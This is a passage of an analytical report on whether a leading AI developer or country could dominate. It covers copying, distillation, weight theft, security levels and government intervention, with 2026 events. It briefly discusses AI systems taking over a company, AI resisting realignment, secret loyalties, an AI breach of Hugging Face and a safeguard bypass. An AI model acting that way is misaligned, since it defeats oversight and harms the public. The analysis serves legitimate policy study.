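The constant k, which doesn't appear in the table, sets the pace of growth. Doubling k halves the time it takes to reach each stage but doesn't change each bloc's share at that stage. In Davidson's basic argument, then, a country dominates because it starts out larger and growth keeps accelerating, however quick that acceleration is. The pace matters only relative to processes whose speed doesn't depend on k, such as copying, politics or the rebuilding of supply chains.

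### Trade and self-sufficiency

The first objection he considers is that countries trade. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely with each other, they would act as one larger economy and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output.

Davidson thinks the leader in AI could achieve economic dominance. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The American share can't literally rise eightfold from 25%, since it would exceed 100%. But if American output rose from a third of everyone else's to eight thirds, the American share would be about 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's output, so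 as a bloc they would not need such a rise.

The next objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Semiconductor production depends on specialised firms in many countries, and the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chip-printing machines before it could make its own replacements. Davidson accepts that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. But if all countries suffered equally, the largest economy would keep its relative position, and it could threaten to end trade in order to negotiate better terms. It could also gradually reduce its dependence on other countries.

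Faster growth helps the leader by shortening the recovery from a loss of output. If output falls to a third of its previous level, recovering takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year but only 11 days if it doubles every week. A government might accept 11 days of hardship for lasting dominance but refuse 19 months. This comparison assumes that the missing industries can be rebuilt as quickly as the rest of the economy grows, which is doubtful for an industry as intricate as chip-making.

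### Diffusion and secrecy

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. A leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can copy them. Buyers can take a robot apart, and developers can train their own AI on the answers of a model they pay to use. OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with computing power.

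He also expects the leader's own companies to spread its technology. AI would supply abundant mental work, which is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and manual labour. Most of these are outside the United States. For example, American AI might tell German workers how to turn an existing factory into a robot factory. If several American companies competed for the contract, the German owners might keep most of the profit, and the robots would build the next generation of robots in Germany.

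To stop this, a government would have to forbid sales that make its companies richer. Davidson thinks that would take a large, coordinated effort, perhaps by a small group that had seized power in a coup, or by the United States and its allies if they wanted to outgrow authoritarian countries. Export controls on AI chips are a first step toward such an allied effort.

Kokotajlo is more optimistic because he thinks one AI project could keep secrets better than a whole economy. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he adds that rivals would have only years or months to steal the secrets, instead of the decades spies had in the Industrial Revolution.

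This addresses the worry about theft better than the worry about sales. Kokotajlo himself raises the problem that a project that sells nothing gives up income and may fall behind rivals that do sell. A leader could avoid this by keeping its best AI for itself and selling products that are hard for rivals to learn from, such as medicines or finished designs.

How quickly followers can copy the leader's technology also depends heavily on what AI they have. Engineers without advanced AI would reverse-engineer a robot at human speed, and by the time they understood it, the leader might have built a better one. But if followers could rent AI nearly as good as the leader's, copying might speed up about as much as invention.

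### The danger of setting a precedent

Davidson's last objection is that a smaller group within a dominant bloc could outgrow the rest of it. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might prefer that no bloc forms at all.

He replies that they might take the risk anyway, as plotters in a coup do, or use AI to make binding promises not to split again. He gives more weight to two other replies. A shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government can stop half its economy from breaking away. This last reply relies on force inside the country, so an analysis of economic growth alone can't show that it would work.

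### Resources in space

Even a country with 90% of world output might not keep that share, because its growth would slow as technology approached physical limits, and other countries would eventually reach the same limits. But Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's energy, so a country that expanded into space first could secure far more resources than the whole world now uses.

If each country claimed space resources in proportion to its output, no one's share would change. But a country that had 90% of output when the claims were made would keep 90% permanently, because its rivals could copy its technology but not its territory. If the first to arrive could take nearly everything, a country with 60% of output might end up with over 90% of the solar system's resources. Davidson leaves open whether space would work like this. Other countries might also anticipate this and resist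 while they still could.

A temporary AI lead is more valuable if the leader can use it to claim enough resources to dominate the economy. The leader then only has to stay ahead until it has claimed them, which is likely to take less time the faster its economy grows.

### Could one company do it?

In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating AI research before anyone else. It could then protect the monopoly by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable laws or sabotaging its rivals.

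Next, the company would need more physical capital (factories, machines and infrastructure) than everyone else combined. Davidson puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy, so the company would have to build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months before a rival matched its AI, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings.

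The company needs about 8.6 doublings to multiply its capital by 400, so, as with a fixed lead in capability, the outcome depends on the length of the monopoly divided by the doubling time. The calculation slightly favours the company because it holds the rest of the world's capital constant.

Davidson originally thought such rapid growth unlikely because he expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI arrived. He later added that the relevant moment is the end of a software intelligence explosion, when AI would be much more capable. He thinks this makes success more plausible, but still unlikely. A company would find it easier than a country to refuse trades that help its rivals, but its own government would have strong security reasons to intervene. If capital doubled only once a year, the company would have to hold off both its rivals and its government for more than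 eight years.

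## How long a lead lasts: catching up, copying and theft

Davidson gave his imaginary company nine months before a rival matched its AI. Today's leading developers rarely stay ahead of each other for that long. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, but the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted slightly more than three months, according to Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median model held first place for about seven weeks.

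Seven weeks may understate how far ahead the leading company was. A model loses first place as soon as a better one appears, even if the same company made both. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro seven weeks later. The scores are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4, but its range of plausible values starts at 155.8, below the score of 156.6 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of the 17 changes may therefore be noise.

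### How far behind the followers are

Chinese developers trail by more. Every model to top Epoch AI's index since 2023 came from the United States, and Epoch finds that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Their lag also shows how soon everyone else can get abilities like the leader's.

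Several organisations have measured these lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for the general index and for more specialised tests. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in the table come from another Chinese company, Z.ai.

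| Tester and date | Follower | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models | General index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
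| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The gap shows no clear trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI thinks China is falling further behind, while an index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap. AISI found that the lag in hacking, which was 6–10 months for models from early and mid-2025, had since narrowed.

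Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. CAISI, which used some private tests, placed V4 Pro closer to the older GPT-5, although the model nearly matched the best American models in mathematics. If developers tune their models to well-known public tests, followers will look closer to the leaders on those tests than they really are.

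The lag also varies greatly between skills. When Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, came out in July 2026, it beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasts this with earlier estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind. K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index that month, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

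K3 was much further behind in hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of exploiting software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. A follower can therefore nearly match the leader in commercially useful skills but be well behind in one that matters more for coercion.

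### Why the measured lag may understate the lead

Each lag in the table measures how long ago the leader had the abilities that the follower has now. The clock-time lead depends on how long the follower will take to catch up, which nobody can measure in advance. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example of the difference. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's index, matching a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but by then Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

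The two measures agree if both developers move along the same curve at the same pace, but they differ when the leader has just jumped ahead. The best open-weight models in Epoch AI's comparison are 4 months, or 8 points, behind. OpenAI took more than 8 months to gain 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the followers improve at that pace, they will need about twice as long to reach today's frontier as the 4-month figure suggests.

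In April 2026, two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had ever observed. AISI also warns that its figures don't predict how soon open-weight models will match them. Epoch's figure of 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 suggests that open-weight models hadn't done so by the autumn.

Developers also finish models before they release them. Suppose the leader finishes a model five months before release, and the follower finishes one a month before release. If the public lag is four months, the real lag is eight. The gap between the public and real lags is the difference between the two delays, so the public figure would be right if both developers waited equally long.

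During a takeoff, secrecy becomes more valuable, so the leader may wait longer before releasing a model. Even a released model may be weaker than the version inside the company. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for their hacking tests, but those safeguards stay on in the public versions. The models' developers can therefore use hacking skills that they don't sell.

Other errors make the lead look longer than it is. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them. Chinese developers can hold models back too, and Alibaba has recently shown signs of releasing fewer openly. On balance, the leading laboratories' internal lead is probably longer than the public figures indicate, but no one outside them can say by how much.

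### What leaks, and what it is worth

Followers stay close partly by doing good research and partly by copying. Copying narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. A technique that makes everyone's training twice as efficient leaves that ratio unchanged.

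Followers learn from published ideas what is possible and which approaches to try. After OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, several competitors produced similar models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

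But a follower that learns an idea still has to train a model that uses it. Epoch AI supposes that this would take about three months, even if the follower understood everything on the day of release. If research became much faster while training runs still took three months, a follower that relied on published ideas would stay at least three months behind, and the leader would make far more progress in that time. The leader can also read the follower's papers, and download the follower's model if the weights are open.

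People who change jobs bring unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. But people move to the leading labs as well as away from them, and the leaders pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore doubts that hiring and published ideas together could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

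Training a model on a stronger rival's answers, usually called distillation, probably helps followers most. It transfers some skills much better than others. DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion parameters (learned numbers) at a time. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 93% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%, but only 49% on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 72%.

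Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The follower still has to train its model by trial and error to make it reason well in many settings. Distillation also works only while the leader gives rivals access to its best model. The leader could prevent it by keeping the model for itself or for selected customers, though it would lose sales.

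The largest cases of alleged copying in 2026 involve distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (word fragments) this way, whereas about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of R1's ability. The Korea Times reports that on 8 September the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from advanced American models in a targeted way.

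These accusations come from a competitor and a rival government, and they don't show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from copying. Blocking access would lengthen the lag if distillation accounts for much of that ability, but would change little if the Chinese companies could have reached nearly the same level on their own.

### Whether security decides the outcome

Stealing the weights is different because it transfers the whole trained system at once, so the thief doesn't have to repeat the research or the training run. At any takeoff speed, theft cuts the lag to nearly zero, whether the leader was three months or three years ahead. The argument that security decides the outcome rests on this, since even a long lead can be lost if security is weak. A thief willing to take fewer precautions might even overtake the leader.

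In the earlier example of lag, attack and defence, the attack takes 30 days and the defence takes 3. If a thief had fully caught up but a shortage of chips made its defence take five times as long, the defence would still be ready 15 days before the attack.

How likely theft is depends on who tries it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) introduced five security levels, which it defines by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

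- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professionals who attack opportunistically.
- Level 3 stops criminal gangs and insiders.
- Level 4 stops most ordinary operations by the most capable states.
- Level 5 stops those states even when the theft is one of their top priorities.

Ways to protect the weights include keeping fewer copies, limiting who can reach them, checking staff, and making it hard to move large files out of a data centre. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 to protect against criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but it did not claim that they would stop the most capable states, so they would fall short of level 4. Developers have good reason not to publish their remaining weaknesses, so outsiders can't easily tell which level each company has reached in 2026.

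A developer can also drop a security level without changing anything, because the levels are defined by which attackers it can stop, and AI is making attackers more capable. K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. That network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about a well-protected laboratory. But Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on six releases of a web browser for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders can use AI too, and the leader's defenders have the best models.

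The accusations of 2026 concern model outputs rather than stolen weights. That is weak evidence that the weights are safe, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the victim may never notice. A thief also has less reason to steal when good open-weight models are free. Stealing a frontier model gains the thief only its lead over the best model they already have, which might be a few months of progress now but would be much more during a fast takeoff.

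### One theft with unequal chips

A thief still needs chips to run and improve what it has stolen. Suppose a rival is six months behind and has a tenth of the leader's chips. If capability, measured as the useful work an AI does per chip, doubles every month, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable as the rival's and does 640 times as much work in total. Stealing the weights once closes the 64-fold gap in capability, but the leader can still run ten times as many copies of the same system.

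After the theft, both sides keep improving their copies. If research speed rises with the square root of the number of chips, the thief works about 32% as fast as the leader and falls another 0.68 months behind every month.

| Doubling time | Leader's total advantage before the theft | Just after it | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14 times | 10 times | 11 times |
| 3 months | 40 times | 10 times | 16 times |
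| 1 month | 640 times | 10 times | 41 times |

When capability doubles once a year, theft makes little difference, because most of the leader's advantage comes from its chips. When it doubles every month, theft removes most of the advantage, and three months later the leader has regained only a small part of it. Security therefore matters most in a fast takeoff, which is also when people usually argue that speed will protect the leader.

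In this example, the thief is six months behind again after about nine months, whatever the doubling time. If research speed were proportional to the number of chips, this would take less than seven months. One theft therefore helps the thief for a similar length of time at any takeoff speed, but far more progress happens in that time if takeoff is fast. A thief that could take the latest weights every three months would never be more than about two months behind, so lasting access to the leader's systems is much more damaging than a single theft.

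The calculation leaves out the time the thief needs to get the stolen system running on its own hardware. It also treats total AI work as what matters, but a rival that needs only a few thousand copies of the system to secure its most important computers could manage with far fewer chips than one that has to outproduce the leader.

### How long chips will hold followers back

Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and the difficulty of making advanced chips hold China back. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them abroad. In the longer run, the gap depends on how well smuggling and renting work, how fast China's own chip production grows, and how hard its government pushes for AGI.

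More recent reporting also points towards a longer lag. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. This forecast fits the view that followers have depended on access to American chips and models.

Cheaper models partly make up for a shortage of chips. At list prices, AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 per attempt with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Prices may not reflect how much computing a model needs, but a seventy-fold difference suggests that a follower could run many more copies than its chip count implies. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within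 a year. A chip shortage therefore mainly keeps followers from the newest abilities.

Chips could matter more once AI does much of the research. The developer with the most chips could then run the most AI systems doing research, and the capability gap between it and a rival could widen even if the ratio of their chips stayed the same. Epoch AI thinks this effect is small now but will probably grow within a few years. If so, takeoff speed and the chip advantage would reinforce each other.

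### When few people know the secrets

Kokotajlo argues that automated research would also stop most leaks. In a discussion with Davidson, he said that almost no people would still hold important secrets, and that a human spy can't join a company staffed by AI systems in a data centre. He thinks it would not be hard to stop those systems from leaking, and that a developer would become much harder to hack as an intelligence explosion progressed.

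Davidson agrees that spying and hacking would decline, but suspects they account for only a small part of diffusion. Rivals would still learn from what the leader sold and published, even if it employed few people.

Automation also makes the weights much more valuable to steal, although it would leave fewer people to bribe or recruit. Once AI does the research, a thief who copies the weights gets the researchers as well as the product. Kokotajlo's claim therefore depends on the leader's AI being better at defence than its rivals are at attack. The large American lead over K3 in hacking gives this some support, but a state attempting the theft would also have skilled people of its own and could recruit the leader's remaining staff.

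Even without theft, a follower could use its own AI to copy the leader's products, but Davidson accepted that a six-month lag might make this too slow in a very fast software explosion. He estimated that the lag could mean a millionfold difference in effective compute, which he compared to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who also think four times as fast and are much smarter.

Davidson thinks the followers might still catch up once such an explosion ends and software stops improving quickly. They could then get AI about as good as the leader's, and they would have time to close the rest of the gap if factories and robots took many more years to spread. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have more than half of the world economy by then, measured by its usefulness for further growth. Davidson conceded that this would be enough if the leader's physical capital grew that fast, but he thinks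 it is hard to know whether capital could double in less than three months so soon after the explosion.

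## Government intervention in the leading developer

Davidson's hypothetical company would have to hold off its own government as well as its rivals. Unlike a rival, the government doesn't need to catch up technologically to stop the leader, because it already has police, courts and an army, and can usually reach the company's offices and data centres. But it has to act before the company is strong enough to resist, and by stepping in it may become the dominant actor itself.

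### What each kind of intervention does

| Intervention | Chance that one firm dominates | Chance that anyone dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Slightly lower, because officials get earlier warning | Little direct effect |
| Licensing | Lower if regulators restrain the leader, higher if the rules keep out its competitors | The same |
| Forced sharing | Lower | Lower |
| Break-up | Lower | Lower at home, but a foreign leader may gain |
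| Direction of a private firm | Lower | Higher, because the state gains the use of the best AI |
| Nationalisation of all domestic developers | Close to zero | Higher, because the state gains everyone's chips, staff and AI |

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a licensing bill in September 2026. It would ban superintelligent AI permanently, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and require companies to get authorisation before developing or distributing advanced models. The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). A regulator with these powers could stop a leader from widening its lead. But expensive licences would favour large developers, and Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that big companies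 with a technological lead often lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests two ways to force the leading developer to share its models. The developer would have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best one. It would also have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

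The second rule would limit the leader's advantage over its customers to a factor of ten in effective compute. At the current growth of 12- to 15-fold a year, that is a lead of 10 to 11 months. American developers have rarely been that far ahead of each other recently, so the rule would make little difference today. The permitted lead would shrink as progress sped up. If effective compute doubled every week, it would be just over three weeks. But officials would have to enforce the rule within those weeks, and buyers would need enough chips to run what they bought.

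Breaking up an AI developer differs from breaking up a railway because each new company can keep a full copy of the weights. The successors would start with equally good AI and would only have to divide the chips and staff. With fewer of both, each would do research more slowly than the original company, which could help a foreign rival.

Direction and nationalisation stop a company from dominating by giving the state control of its AI. If the government takes over only one laboratory, the others can still compete with it. Taking over all of them would prevent any company from dominating, but the country still might. A government could also buy a partial stake. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump was open to this idea in June 2026. A minority stake would earn the government money but not necessarily give it control.

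### Why a company is an unlikely winner

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that a company is the least likely winner. This view depends on the government's ability to monitor the company, as well as on its greater force and its power to take control. The government's advantage in force is hard to dispute at the start of a takeoff, because a company's AI runs in data centres that need outside electricity and that soldiers can enter however clever the software is. To resist, the company would first have to build weapons, hide copies of its AI abroad or gain control of systems that the government depends on. Building weapons takes time, but an AI that was very good at hacking might disrupt the government's communications much sooner.

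The government's ability to monitor the leading developer is more doubtful. In June 2026, the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models after a "trusted partner" reported a way round the safeguards on one of them, Claude Fable 5. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the partner as Amazon. Officials relied on another company's report about a model that was already public. They would find it harder to learn what a developer was doing with an unreleased model, and an intelligence explosion would probably begin with one.

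A government that seizes the company may still not control its AI. Forethought expects a private developer to align its AI by default with its chief executive or the company's system of governance. Officials who took over would need staff able and willing to realign the AI, and the AI might not cooperate.

The argument also assumes that the government wants to step in. If it sees the leading developer as a national asset, it may protect the company instead. Jay Clayton, whom Trump chose in October to lead federal work on AI, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026). A government that thinks this way might hesitate to weaken its leading developer even if it worried about the company's power.

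### If the company controls the government

Kokotajlo suggests that a company could win control of its government by lobbying and activism, in which case it wouldn't need to fight the government. In the version he usually imagines, AI systems that the company built or bought have already taken over the company. If the company did win control, Forethought's three reasons would all favour it, because it could use the government's force, surveillance and legal powers.

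AI companies already try to shape the rules that apply to them. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes a bill that Anthropic has drafted for Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could bring a case, and only federal judges in Washington could halt the model. A company that became dominant by outcompeting everyone might never meet any of these conditions.

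Officials may also have a financial interest in the industry. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* reports that a draft House resolution alleges the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser had invested in at least 449 companies tied to AI while trying to remove government obstacles.

But this kind of influence falls far short of control. In the same year that Anthropic drafted a bill, the government restricted its models and defeated it in an appeals court. Developers also compete with each other for influence, and elections can undo their gains. Early counts after November's midterms gave the Democrats at least 54 seats in the Senate and 252 in the House. Novak, in *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*, expects the new majorities to start investigations that could make cooperating with Trump look like a bad business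 decision.

Takeoff speed could help or hinder a company that wanted to capture its government. A slow takeoff would give the company years to gain influence by ordinary means, but more elections would take place in that time. A fast takeoff might give it far more persuasive AI before officials understood what was happening.

### Whether the government can act in time

Let W be the time from the start of takeoff until officials realise what is happening, D the time they then need to decide on a response and carry it out, and T the time from the start of takeoff until the company can resist. The government acts in time if:

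W + D < T

Suppose officials notice after 60 days and need another 90 to respond. Their response takes effect on day 150, which is early enough if the company needs a year before it can resist, but 30 days too late if it needs only 120 days.

A visible accident can prompt the government to start responding earlier. If an accident alarms officials 45 days before takeoff begins, W is −45, and the same 90-day response takes effect on day 45. A legislature could also approve emergency powers in advance, which might cut the response time, D, from 90 days to 10.

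| Case | Officials notice | Response takes effect | Company can resist after a year | Company can resist after 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | Day 60 | Day 150 | In time | 30 days late |
| Early accident | Day −45 | Day 45 | In time | In time |
| Emergency powers | Day 60 | Day 70 | In time | In time |

In the lag-attack-defence model, takeoff time cancelled out because both the leader and the follower went through a takeoff. A legislature or ministry does not go through one, so a faster takeoff leaves it less time to intervene unless it uses AI to work faster.

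Officials might notice a fast takeoff sooner because the changes would be more striking, but they could still have too little time to respond. Suppose they always notice halfway through the period before the company can resist intervention. A response that takes 90 days then works only if that period is longer than 180 days.

### How fast the US government reacted in 2026

The quickest major intervention came on 12 June, when the Commerce Department required Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5, released less than two weeks earlier, and a similar model, Claude Mythos 5. The order gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Because the order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees, the company switched off both models for all its customers.

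The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic promised to deal with the risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* calls the order the most significant US intervention in an AI company's operations up to then. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

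Officials did this without a law designed for it. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that the United States has no licensing system for the most advanced AI, no mandatory testing before release, and no legal authority to halt its development before it becomes too dangerous. The Commerce Department used export controls instead, which raised questions about whether they can lawfully cover access to a model.

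The order was also poorly suited to stopping a company from becoming dominant. It didn't apply to Anthropic's American staff, who could keep using the models while customers couldn't. During a takeoff, an order like this might widen the gap between the leader and everyone else.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much longer the courts can take. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 3 March, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon exclude Claude from its contracts.

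In August, a federal judge in California rejected one of the designations as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic has since challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The rulings came about six and seven months after the Pentagon acted, so if takeoff is short, a company might not win its case until after the takeoff is over.

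The appeals ruling may make it easier for the government to act quickly in future. The court asked only whether the Pentagon's decision was reasonable and did not require hostile intent by the company, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The Pentagon had also skipped legally required procedures before making the decision, but the judges treated this as harmless, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic still grew despite its exclusion from military contracts, and by the end of June its latest funding round had valued it at $965 billion.

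The government was slower to respond after OpenAI's AI systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. AFP reports that this and later incidents increased concern in Washington about AI. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding".

On 4 October, he announced that Clayton would lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do, and it will review how companies report breaches and other incidents. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the force will recommend ways to strengthen the government's response under existing powers. The report should appear around February 2027, about seven months after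 the breach.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. The task force is meant to coordinate law enforcement, protect American AI from misuse and support innovation, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The Sanders and Casar bill was still in committee that month. Four months after the breach, none of these steps had given the government a new power to stop a developer. This was partly because Trump has resisted tighter regulation, arguing that a slowdown could help Chinese companies.

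An early accident therefore helps only if officials use the extra time. The June order suggests they can act within weeks if they are willing to stretch existing powers, which would be fast enough for a takeoff of several months but not for one of several days. But the Commerce Department was worried about misuse of a model, and the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use of Claude. Neither was trying to stop a company from becoming too powerful, so these cases are weak evidence of whether officials would recognise that danger.

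### A single Western project

A government could also act before takeoff by merging the West's leading AI projects into one. In a 2024 paper, Forethought tentatively concludes that this would do more harm than good, though it finds the question very unclear.

The case for a single project is that Western companies would no longer have to race each other, and racing may lead them to neglect safety. Pooling their chips might also speed up research and extend the American lead over China. With a longer lead, the United States could slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Forethought thinks safety work would be especially valuable. Security might improve too, because the government would have fewer systems to protect and could devote its best resources to them.

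Forethought has doubts about each of these benefits:

- Regulation could restrain a race between several companies, and competition gives them reasons to examine each other's systems and publish safety research.
- China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one, for instance by blockading Taiwan.
- A central project might be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and if its purpose was to beat China, pausing it could be politically difficult.
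- China would have more reason to steal the weights, and if the project grew much larger than the companies it replaced, it might have more people and buildings to protect.

Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good AI at reasonable prices, which gives everyone else access to it. A monopoly could keep its best systems for itself. Fewer independent experts would also be in a position to notice if insiders had secretly made the AI loyal to themselves. And because the project would work closely with the US government, a small group might gain control of both and set up a permanent dictatorship.

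As safeguards, the government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But as a monopoly, the project would share its technology only as long as the policy lasted, whereas companies in a competitive market share theirs to avoid losing business. Forethought hasn't seen a plan that it thinks would still work once the project was very powerful.

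Forethought disagrees with those who think a single project is inevitable and so favour starting one early and designing it well. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if revenue is more than twice the cost of training, two developers could divide the market equally and both make a profit. The government can also protect national security through contracts and partnerships without merging the developers. Forced sharing and outside oversight could keep the leading company from gaining a decisive advantage.

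*AGI and World Government*, however, prefers a government-led project to a private one. Forethought argues that company boards were not designed to govern countries and that democratic governments have more legitimacy. The two positions are compatible because the later note considers a case where the first project to build AGI becomes a world government. Who controls a project matters most if it is going to dominate anyway, but if several projects could keep each other in check, merging them might create the dominant actor that competition would have prevented, even in a slow takeoff.

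Takeoff speed would also affect how a government-led project began. Forethought expects that if a private company reaches AGI first, the government will intervene hastily and without involving other countries. In a slow takeoff, legislators could decide, before the project became powerful, who would control it and what it would be allowed to do. In a fast one, officials might have to take over the company before working out safeguards, and by then the people in charge would have much more power to refuse them.

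## Mergers between AI developers

Developers can also combine without government involvement. A company that merged with its rivals could gather enough computing power, staff and unpublished research to become dominant, even if AI never improves quickly.

### How a merger changes the balance

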